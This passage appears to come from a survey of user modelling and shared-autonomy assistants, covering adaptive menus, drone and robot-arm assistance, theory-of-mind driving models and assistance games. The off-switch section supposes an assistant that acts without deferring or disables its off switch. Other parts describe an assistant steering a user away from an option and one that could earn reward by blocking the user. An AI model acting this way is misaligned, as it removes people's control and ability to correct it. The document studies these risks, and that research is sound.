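$T_D$ is the time to search the menu and decide, $T_M$ is the time to move, and $w$ weights accuracy against speed. The last term adds 1 when the character matches the target. Because the assistant shares this reward, it gets more reward by making the simulated user faster, and the clicks give it enough information to do this. Someone who has just chosen a blue shirt probably won't need another shirt, and someone who presses "Next" probably wanted none of the items shown.

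At each step, the assistant fills the slots, the simulated user picks one, the cursor moves, and each policy receives its reward. The policies train together for about 36 hours. Training starts with characters that need few changes, and the average number of changes rises slightly whenever the pair completes over 90% of its tasks. Training them together matters because people use an adaptive menu differently from a fixed one, so recordings from the fixed menu can't show how users will respond to an adaptive one.

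### Fewer clicks but no time saved

Langerak and colleagues tested the toolbar with 12 people, who were asked to finish quickly and avoid unnecessary clicks. They compared it with the fixed menu and with two standard classifiers, which predicted the next item from over 3,000 recorded interactions by six other people. The last column shows the average time divided by the average number of clicks.

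| Menu | Clicks per task | Time per task (s) | Time per click (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.19 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| MARLUI | 4.23 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Support vector machine | 4.40 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Bayes classifier | 4.12 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

All three adaptive menus needed significantly fewer clicks than the fixed one. MARLUI did not differ significantly from the two classifiers, although a study of 12 people could miss a modest difference. This is good evidence that a simulated user can replace recorded data. The saving in data was small here, since the classifiers needed clicks from only six people and didn't improve with more. The saving would matter more for a kind of interface that nobody has used yet, or for one whose layout keeps changing.

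None of the adaptive menus was significantly faster than the fixed one. Langerak and colleagues suggest that people learned where things were in the fixed menu, and neither the simulated user nor the reward accounts for this learning. Consistent with this, people took about 50% longer over each click when the menu kept changing, perhaps because they had to reread it each time. A menu that saves clicks can therefore demand more attention, and users who have learned a fixed menu lose the ability to act without looking when it starts to change.

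The study measured only clicks and time, so it offers no direct evidence about agency. Every participant also had a target character to copy, so the experiment could not detect whether the toolbar influences what people choose. Someone designing their own character might take the blue backpack because it is on the toolbar and the pink one is a few clicks away.

The toolbar's user model is implicit, but its training depends on a largely explicit one. The simulated user has a stated goal and trade-off between speed and accuracy, and a formula for its hand movements. A designer can adjust these directly, but correcting the finished assistant means changing the simulated user and training again. Any error in the explicit model also carries over into the implicit one, as probably happened here because the explicit model left out familiarity.

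### Simulated users who adapt to the assistant

The simulated user in MARLUI learns to use the menu as the menu changes. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, instead wrote the user's adaptation into the model. Their simulated pilots often misjudge where the landing platform is, and revise their estimate $\hat G$ at each step. Leaving out scaling constants, the rule is

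$$\hat G_{\text{new}}=\hat G+c\,(a-h)+p\,(G-\hat G)$$

where $G$ is the true position of the platform, $a$ the assistant's last action and $h$ the pilot's. A pilot with high proficiency $p$ quickly corrects a mistake. A pilot with high conformity $c$ shifts their aim in whatever direction the assistant pushes. Two further parameters describe how abruptly the pilot moves the joystick and how fast they like to fly. Each practice landing used a new pilot with random values for all four.

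An assistant that trains with compliant pilots could learn to lead them to whichever platform is easiest. Backman and colleagues' reward discourages this by penalising the drone's distance from the platform the pilot originally wanted. The drone flies at the average of the pilot's and assistant's commands, and the reward also penalises any difference between the two.

Twenty-eight people each landed a real drone ten times with an assistant's help and ten times without. They stood 11 metres from the centre of a grid of nine platforms, a distance at which depth is hard to judge, and the researchers named the target platform for each landing. The assistant had never been trained with a person and was not given the target platform, but it raised the success rate from 51% to 98%. It intervened little when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the platform, and more as the pilot's intention became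 clearer.

Most pilots (85%) trusted the assistant, but 49% agreed that flying without it gave them more freedom. When asked what they liked most, 29% mentioned how subtle the help was, and some hadn't noticed it. When asked what they disliked most, 21% mentioned being unsure what it was doing, and one called it "completely invisible". Another 18% disliked its automatic landing near the platform, and some wanted to adjust their position first. Users can mistake help they don't notice for their own skill, and they can't tell which movements are their own.

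An assistant performed worse when its users differed from the simulated pilots it had trained with. One trained on an earlier model with only conformity and proficiency landed successfully in 82% of simulated trials, compared with 96% for one trained on all four parameters. The test pilots came from the four-parameter model, which favoured the second assistant, so the comparison does not show which model is closer to real people. Reddy and colleagues had found a similar effect. The simulated player who never used the main engine succeeded 46% of the time with an assistant trained on that player, and at most 10% with assistants trained on the other players.

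### Nudging commands towards what an expert would do

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) train an assistant only on recordings of experts, so it has a model of good behaviour but not of the user. They avoid simulated users because an assistant trained with unrealistic ones may not work with real people. They also avoid task rewards, which are hard to specify.

The method uses a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case expert actions. During training, a program adds noise to the recorded actions in small steps, and a neural network learns to remove it. To correct a user's command $h$, the assistant first adds $k$ steps of noise:

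$$\tilde h=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;h+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $k$ increases. The network then denoises $\tilde h$ as if it were a noisy expert action.

The designer chooses how many of the $K$ possible steps to use. The command passes through unchanged if no steps are used, but using all of them erases it, and the assistant then does something an expert might have done for any goal in the recordings. If the user nudges a stick to +0.3, where +1 is fully right, the noisy command still points right 99.9% of the time at $\bar\alpha_k=0.99$, 82% at 0.9, and 62% at 0.5.

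Simulations with two possible goals showed the same pattern. The user reached the intended goal much more often with moderate noise, but with maximum noise the assistant went to each goal about half the time. Its movements were still smooth and competent, so an observer who didn't know the user's goal would have seen nothing wrong.

In Lunar Lander, 17 people succeeded in 1.8% of rounds alone and 32% with help, but a simulated player who gave no input succeeded in 27% of rounds with the same method. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but much of the improvement may come from competent flying that had little to do with what the players wanted. In a variant where players had to reach a point in the air, people's success rate rose from 17% to 35% with help, while the inactive player reached 20%, so the user's intent may account for more of the improvement there. With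 a real robot arm, 14 people placed a disc on one of two posts. Their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and the task took about a third fewer steps. Participants in these studies also rated the assistant as more responsive than direct control.

### Faster correction and its costs

Adding random noise can send a good command towards the wrong expert action, and removing the noise takes many steps. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the added noise and treats the user's command as an expert action that is already noisy. The designer chooses how much noise to assume, which again sets the balance between following the command and correcting it. A second network, trained to imitate the many-step noise removal, does it in one step. This takes 1 or 2 milliseconds in Lunar Lander, compared with 10 to 19 for the older method.

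A simulated player who sometimes acted at random succeeded 26% of the time alone, 56% with the older method and 85% with the new one. The older method was better for a player who was merely slow (93% against 80%). In a simulated task that involved plugging in a charger with half a millimetre of clearance, users succeeded 17% to 32% of the time without help and 29% to 70% with the new method, depending on the user, but never with the older method. Sun and colleagues attribute the older method's failure to its sensitivity to the noise settings.

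Ten people also used a version of the new method to insert pegs with a real robot arm. They succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts with help and 40 of 60 without. The difference is encouraging but small, and the experiment didn't compare the method with any other form of assistance.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained on a narrow set of expert recordings may reject movements that are safe but unconventional. A broader set would allow more variety, but make it harder to tell essential techniques from incidental ones. They also suggest adjusting the strength of the help to how competent each command seems. One of the three ways *SAPS* combines commands is a simple version of this, in which the blend depends on how closely the user and the pretrained policy agree in direction. On real hardware, all three succeeded significantly more often than direct control. But an assistant that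 judges competence by similarity to experts will work against unusual plans, as Assistron's prior does.

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, raise a more practical objection. A method that needs a competent expert policy has to solve the whole task first, and by then the user's control may no longer be the bottleneck. They return to simulated users, but build them from less than five minutes of real recordings. The simulated user picks one of the recorded commands similar to the current one and replays the few that followed it, with small random disturbances. The assistant practises with this user in simulation and learns only a small correction to add to each command.

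In their study, 12 novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced users threaded nuts, all with less than a millimetre of clearance. With the assistant, novices succeeded more often and experienced users worked faster. Participants also reported lower workload and higher satisfaction. The user decides where the hand goes and the assistant handles the final alignment, a division of labour similar to that in the quadrotor study.

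However, a simulated user built from recordings can't learn. Sha and colleagues assume that people give much the same commands with help as without it. This is more plausible when the assistant makes corrections of a few millimetres than when it flies half the route. Nearly a third of Backman's drone pilots said they had needed time to learn how to work with their assistant.

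## How explicit and implicit models compare when data are few or assumptions are wrong

An explicit user model needs little data because its designer specifies most of it in advance, but the designer may be wrong about how people behave. A learned policy relies on fewer assumptions but needs more examples. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared both approaches, and one in between, on the same driving task. They used a computer program as the other driver, which let them control how much data each method received and whether the explicit model's assumptions were true.

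### Merging in front of a simulated driver

A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. The simulated driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot car earns the most reward by merging in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. It can also wait for the driver to pass and then merge behind them, which is safe but slow.

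The explicit approach uses a *theory of mind*, which *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) defines as the capacity to explain, predict and justify what others do by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to them. Here the robot car models the driver as maximising a reward, a weighted sum of features such as distance from other cars, position in the lane and forward progress. It learns the weights from recorded driving. Like Sadigh's planner, it then chooses its own actions by predicting that the driver will respond in the way that maximises this reward.

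The *black-box* approach trains a neural network to predict the driver's next moves from the recent movements of both cars and the robot car's plan. The robot car plans with these predictions in the same way, but nothing in the network represents what the driver wants. The implicit approach trains a policy by trial and error.

The theory-of-mind model and the black-box model both started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. Swamy and colleagues then added different kinds of data.

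| Method | Further training data | Reward as the data increased |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Robot car holding a steady speed near the driver | High from the start, then higher |
| Black box | The same | No improvement |
| Black box | The robot car's own attempts, collected repeatedly | No improvement |
| Black box | Its own attempts, plus examples of the best possible driving | Roughly matched theory of mind, with about ten times the data |
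| Learned policy | Its own attempts | Far lower, even with several orders of magnitude more data |

The learned policy was at a disadvantage because, unlike the other methods, it had no model of the cars' physics and so couldn't plan ahead.

### Why the black box never learned to merge

After training on the solo recordings, the theory-of-mind model and the black-box network made very similar predictions, but they differed in how those predictions changed when the robot car changed its plan. The solo recordings contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so the network predicted that the driver would carry on whatever the robot car did. The theory-of-mind model included a cost for getting close to other cars, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a merging car, although no recording showed this. The steady-speed recordings didn't help the network much because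 they contained only mild reactions.

More surprisingly, the network didn't improve with data from the robot car's own attempts. Suppose the car gets a reward of 5 for merging in front if the driver slows down, −10 if the driver doesn't, and 2 for waiting. If the network predicts that the driver won't slow down, the car waits, and the driver passes without slowing down, as predicted. After a thousand such attempts, the network's predictions have all been correct, but it still has no information about what happens when the car pulls in front.

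Small errors also grow as the controller plans further ahead, because each wrong prediction takes it into situations that the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, the total error rises with the square of the number of steps, so planning twice as many steps ahead can quadruple the error.

The black-box model needs examples of drivers' stronger reactions. One way to collect them is to cut in front of drivers and record how they respond, but recordings of people merging in front of each other might provide the same information more safely.

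### When the driver breaks the assumptions

In that comparison, the driver behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind model assumed, which is the best case for an explicit model. Swamy and colleagues then created eight drivers who broke its assumptions. Three planned differently: one couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one swerved away as soon as the robot car angled towards its lane, and one looked only one step ahead. The other five had different preferences or limits: one disliked having a car in front more than one alongside, one could turn and accelerate only half as hard, one disliked having cars in its blind spots, one drove slowly and stopped in a panic when a car came close behind, and one was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot car.

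The theory-of-mind model did better at first with all of these drivers. Given enough data and examples of good driving, the black-box model matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

This was partly because the theory-of-mind model's mistakes happened to help. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the robot car merged in front. Merging was the worse choice over the few steps the controller planned ahead, but it brought more reward over the whole drive because the robot car wasn't stuck behind the trucks. With a more accurate prediction, the car waited and got less reward.

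This test measures the robot car's own reward, so it counts as a success that the aggressive driver wanted to stay in front and ended up behind. A model that overestimates how readily people give way can therefore score well, because it makes the controller drive more aggressively.

Swamy and colleagues also took models trained with the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The theory-of-mind model generally transferred better. Several of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the model kept predicting that they would give way. The black-box model predicted poorly because the altered drivers' behaviour differed from its training data.

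The study involved no real drivers and only one task. The researchers chose that task because predictions matter in it. In an earlier version, where the robot car tried to make a driver ahead move aside, almost any prediction led to the right plan. The researchers expect a black-box model to do better than a theory-of-mind model eventually if it has enough of the right data. The results are good evidence that built-in structure helps an assistant act in situations its data don't cover, but they don't show that wrong assumptions are usually harmless.

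### Tests with real people

People are harder to predict with a pure reward model than the simulated drivers were. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, in 18 sessions, and compared several models of a builder who knows what the finished house should look like. The table shows one model of each main type. The prediction error (cross-entropy) is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did.

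| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Combines both | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward model builds far more efficiently than people. The imitation model predicts single actions best, even with only 18 sessions of data, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to what the imitation model would do. It builds at about the same pace as people. In simulation, assistants trained with combined models tended to work best with other simulated builders. Swamy and colleagues had suggested such a mixture.

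*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an explicit model that doesn't assume people maximise anything. A language model takes observations of someone's behaviour and writes many short Python programs that might explain it, such as "go up until you hit a wall, then go down". Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the programs that fit the behaviour better. Each program assigns a probability of $1-\epsilon$ to the action it predicts and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ equally among the others. With six possible actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the observed action has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that didn't, so a single step can change the odds between two programs by a factor of 45.

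Ten people acted out simple routines in a grid world. After observing 20 steps, the method predicted their next actions significantly better than an imitation network, a method that infers goals and beliefs, and a language model asked directly. It was about as accurate as people who watched the same behaviour, though they were better at predicting actions that served a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The task suited the method because participants had been asked to follow routines. In a further test, the programs predicted behaviour in a new layout better than the alternatives did, but that test used scripted characters instead of people.

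### When a consistent mistake looks like a different goal

The noisily rational model allows for random slips. These cancel out as evidence accumulates, but consistent mistakes don't. Suppose a robot arm's camera faces the user, so left and right are reversed, and the user hasn't noticed. They want cup A, but 73% of their pushes go towards cup B. After ten pushes, typically seven towards B and three towards A, an assistant with $\beta=1$ has a belief in cup B of 0.98. After twenty, its belief is above 0.999. With $\beta=0.5$, the belief after ten pushes is 0.88, so the assistant still favours the wrong cup.

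Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that how irrational a person is matters less than whether the assistant assumes the right kind of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good, but the person would have preferred the further one had they known about it.

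Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat consistent mistakes as sensible actions based on a wrong belief about how the vehicle responds. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so they expect a craft to stop sooner than it does. The assistant first watches the user attempt tasks with known goals and looks for the version of physics under which their actions would make the most sense. It can then help with tasks whose goal it doesn't know. It works out where the user expects their input $h_t$ to take the craft, and chooses the action whose real effect comes closest:

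$$a_t=\arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{user}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,h_t)\;\|\;T_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\big)$$

$T_{\text{user}}$ gives the probability of each next state according to the user's beliefs, $T_{\text{real}}$ gives the actual probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the cup example, the assistant would swap left and right. It doesn't need a list of goals, because it only has to infer the next state the user is trying to reach.

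The assistant usually has to watch the user do more than one task. If the user always heads for the same landing site, the assistant could explain any of their actions by assuming they believe every button leads there.

Twelve people played 45 rounds of Lunar Lander with this assistant and 45 without it. Their unassisted play fit a slower version of the game better than the real one, as if they underestimated gravity. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't significant. Most people apparently felt that the game carried out their key presses with or without help, but that with help it also did what they intended.

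The assistant used a model fitted to earlier participants, and models fitted to each new participant afterwards gave the same result, so people seem to have shared the misconception. A model fitted to other people wouldn't capture a more personal mistake. The study compared the assistant only with no help, and the assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever users believed. The method also assumes beliefs stay fixed, so if a user learned the real physics, the assistant would keep correcting a mistake they no longer made.

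An assistant can also change what the user sees instead of what they do. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes a version of Lunar Lander in which the assistant exaggerates the craft's tilt on the screen by an amount fitted to each user. Users then kept the craft more level while still controlling every thruster themselves, although the display they relied on was deliberately inaccurate.

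### How accurate the model has to be

No user model will be perfect, so it matters how quickly the assistant's conclusions get worse as the model's errors grow. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

A tiny error in the assistant's model of the user can, in principle, lead it to infer a completely wrong reward. Suppose a user sets a dial to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant concludes that they like high settings. The user might like low settings but have an occasional habit of choosing exactly 0.9. If the habit covers a narrow enough range, the model is almost perfect overall but wrong about the one action the assistant has observed. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the error has to fall on exactly the actions in the data.

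The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the user's choices change smoothly with their preferences. Roughly, if someone becomes less likely to choose vanilla as they come to like chocolate more, liking chocolate even more won't make them choose vanilla again. (The formal condition is strong log-concavity.) The expected error in the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ then has an upper limit:

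$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true parameters, $\pi^*$ is how the user really behaves, $\tilde\pi$ is the assistant's model, and $c$ measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. Halving the divergence between the model and the user halves the upper bound on the squared error.

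This is a reason to keep improving user models, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is good enough. Suppose the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the user is more short-sighted, with a factor of 0.95. With four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the paper's formula for this bias allows a divergence of up to 640, so it rules out almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. As they changed the assistant's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this network, the assistant's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily. The test is limited because the landing site was a single number and the "true" user was an average of ten people.

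A newer repair reduces the weight of evidence that looks biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply it to language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and this sets the rationality parameter for that choice:

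$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(D_0-D)}}$$

$D_0$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. With $k=10$ and $D_0=0.5$, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, while one with a 90% probability gets 0.02 and so has little influence on training. In tests where about three-quarters of the choices favoured the biased answer, a model trained this way preferred unbiased answers more often than one trained without the adjustment. These tests used simulated biased choices, so the method still needs testing on real ones.

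This method would ignore the user's pushes in the reversed-camera example, while Reddy and colleagues' approach would reinterpret them. Ignoring them is safer if nobody knows what caused the mistake, but it lets the assistant's designer decide which of the user's choices to disregard.

### Steering the user without removing options

In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) study *centaurs*, in which a person and an AI act as a single decision-maker. The AI has to learn how the user makes decisions, but it may never remove an option, even one it considers a mistake. At each step it proposes an action, and the user either accepts it or overrides it with another.

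In Çelikok and colleagues' main example, a user asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and the user will give in to temptation when they get close. The paper models this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $1+\gamma t$. (This $\gamma$ is different from the usual discount factor.) Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the vegan meal is worth 10, the doughnut is worth 6, and the doughnut shop is two steps closer than the restaurant. When the shop is 11 steps away, the discounted value of the meal is 0.71 and that of the doughnut is 0.50. When the shop is one step away, the discounted values are 2.5 for the meal and 3 for the doughnut.

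The simulated user overrides a proposed action $a$ when

$$V-Q(a)>c$$

where $V$ is the value they currently place on their own best plan, $Q(a)$ is the value they place on accepting the proposal, and $c$ is the cost of overriding, such as the effort of taking the wheel. The AI knows neither $\gamma$ nor $c$ and learns about them from the user's overrides.

When $c$ was 0.2 or less, the simulated user overrode the car and went to the doughnut shop. When $c$ was 0.4 or more, the car drove straight past the shop and the user let it. For values in between, the user overrode the car's first attempts. The car then learned to take a slightly longer route that avoided the shop, which the user accepted.

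Overrides can also correct the AI. In another simulation, the user had the right beliefs about how often actions fail and the AI had the wrong ones. The AI inferred the user's beliefs from the overrides and learned to perform about as well as the user.

The cost of overriding largely determines how much protection the rule gives. At 0.4 or more, the user still has every option, but the outcome is the one the AI was aiming for. A car's designer can raise or lower that cost by making it harder or easier to take over. The detour also works by keeping the user away from a choice they would have made. This user had asked for help with eating healthily, but the same method could steer someone who hadn't.

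Having to win the user's acceptance can also make the AI less useful. In another of their examples, a rover has to collect good rocks and can test them from a distance, but the user wrongly believes its sensor is poor. The AI could repeat the measurements until the user is convinced, but this might take longer than driving to every rock. All of these users were simulated, so the studies don't show how real people would respond.

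### Adapting to new users and letting them correct the model

Movement data from one group of users may not represent another. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptor* that people with different habits and skills move differently even when they want the same thing, so collecting examples of every intent, style and situation quickly becomes impractical. They add random variation to a few recordings to imitate a wider range of users, and report consistent results across people with different levels of experience.

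Some newer systems combine explicit and black-box parts. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps an explicit list of possible goals, but uses a language model to predict what a person with each goal would do. A user could check which goal the robot had inferred, but would find it harder to learn why the language model connected that goal with their actions.

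*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that personalised systems keep an explicit, revisable account of the user's mental state and treat behaviour as evidence of that state. Users might be able to correct such an account, but in the experiments above, only the researchers could read the model. Users could influence it through their behaviour, but they couldn't correct a wrong assumption in it directly.

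| User model | Data needed | Transfer to new users | Can a user inspect and correct it? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind based on rewards | Little, if its assumptions are roughly right | Good if they have similar aims | Yes in principle, if the system shows its goals and weights | Mistakes a consistent error for a different goal |
| Theory of mind that also infers beliefs | Recordings of several tasks with known goals | Good for common misconceptions | Yes in principle, if the system shows the beliefs it has inferred | Keeps correcting errors the user no longer makes |
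| Readable programs | About 20 observed steps, plus a pretrained language model | Needs new observations of each user | Yes, if they can read code | Misses actions that serve a goal |
| Black-box predictor | More, including reactions to the assistant's own actions | Poor if they behave differently | Only by checking its predictions | Never learns about reactions it hasn't seen |
| Reward model combined with imitation | 18 sessions in the Minecraft study | Promising in simulation | Partly, since the goal is explicit but the habits are not | Predicts single actions slightly less well than imitation alone |
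| Learned policy | The most, often from simulated users | Poor unless training included similar users | No, correcting it means retraining | Works for the users it trained with and fails with others |

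## Assistance games: the user's goal as something the system must learn

A wrong user model does less harm if the assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants, because the user's next action can still correct it. An *assistance game* makes this uncertainty part of the task. It models the user and the assistant as two players who share a reward that only the user knows.

### The game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied an early version of the assistance game in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). The user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a folder to open on a computer, and then takes turns acting with the assistant. The assistant can observe everything except the goal, and it tries to maximise the user's total reward. The user follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each goal, so the assistant can treat the user as part of its environment.

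Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the user into a second decision-maker. A parameter $\theta$ stands for whatever the user wants. Both players know how likely each value of $\theta$ is at the start, but only the user observes the actual value. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,h_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]$$

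where $h_t$ is the user's action and $a_t$ the assistant's. The robot arms that inferred which cup a user wanted played small assistance games of this kind. So did the adaptive toolbar in MARLUI, since it received the same reward as the simulated user but only the user knew the target character.

The assistant starts with a belief about $\theta$ and updates it after each of the user's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the user and assistant can play optimally even if the assistant remembers only this belief and the current state. The game then reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, which is much easier to solve than most games with private information but still hard. Fern and colleagues showed that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even if the outcome of every action is certain, so no known algorithm solves all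 cases efficiently.

Simple methods can still work well. Suppose the assistant offers a shortcut before each of the user's actions, and the user takes it if it helps and loses nothing if it doesn't. Fern and colleagues proved that an assistant planning only one step ahead then misses, on average, no more shortcuts than the entropy, in bits, of the user's possible goals. If the user is equally likely to want any of eight folders, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses on average at most three shortcuts that it would have offered had it known the folder.

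### What a single action reveals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps someone make office supplies to show what changes when there is a second decision-maker. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the user and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

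A user who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, so a robot that sees two staples can conclude that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Another user might make two staples only if $\theta$ is below a third, and one of each if it is between a third and two thirds. If this user makes two staples, the average is 0.17. To interpret an action, the robot needs to know the user's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

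The user can also choose an action because of what it reveals to the robot about their preferences. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. If the user makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the user values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The user loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the user makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

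*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes users' incentive to behave informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful. An assistant designed for people who simply do the task well may therefore misread experienced users who are trying to teach it. In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots did significantly better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations that just collected the most reward.

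Teaching gives users more influence over the outcome, but only if they know how the assistant will interpret their actions. The best joint strategy assumes that the user and the assistant have agreed on it beforehand, but designers can program only the assistant to follow its part.

### When to let the user decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to examine when an assistant should let itself be overruled. The assistant is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the user. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the user its plan and wait. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

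Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times2-0.4\times3=0$ on average. A perfect user allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to them is worth $0.6\times2=1.2$. A user who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring to them is worth $0.6\times0.8\times2-0.4\times0.2\times3=0.72$. The second row of the table shows what happens when the assistant is more confident that the action is good.

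| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect user | Defer to a user who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.49 |

At a probability of 0.95, the assistant does better by acting than by asking the fallible user. With this user, acting becomes the better choice above about 0.86. At 0.95, the assistant stops deferring once the user's error rate exceeds about 7%. Deferring to a perfect user is never worse than acting, however confident the assistant is.

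Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a belief about the action's value $U$ that follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the user allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is uncertain and the user's decision depends strongly on the action's value. The second is the assistant's expected loss if the user's interventions were random. An autonomous car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's decisions are weak evidence of how well the car is driving.

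These calculations use the error rate in the assistant's user model, which may be wrong. Suppose the user errs only 2% of the time but the rate in the model is 20%. At a probability of 0.95, the assistant acts and earns 1.75 on average, when deferring would have earned 1.86. The user doesn't get to decide and also benefits less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information. Its irrational user always picks the worse option, so deferring to them in the first example would be worth −1.2. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider such a user unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

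A designer could make the assistant defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The off-switch game also leaves out other sources of information. If the assistant could learn the action's value in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide by itself.

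In this game, the assistant defers because the user's answer is informative. The user's control over the decision has no value in itself unless the user's reward includes it. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking an instruction to shut down above the whole task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. They acknowledge that such a ranking would be hard for an assistant to learn from people's choices.

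### Learning to build one of 10^400 houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for short lists of possible goals, usually fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in their simplified version of Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds $10^{400}$. Only the user can see the blueprint of the finished house. The user and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

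Ordinary trial-and-error learning failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the user from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

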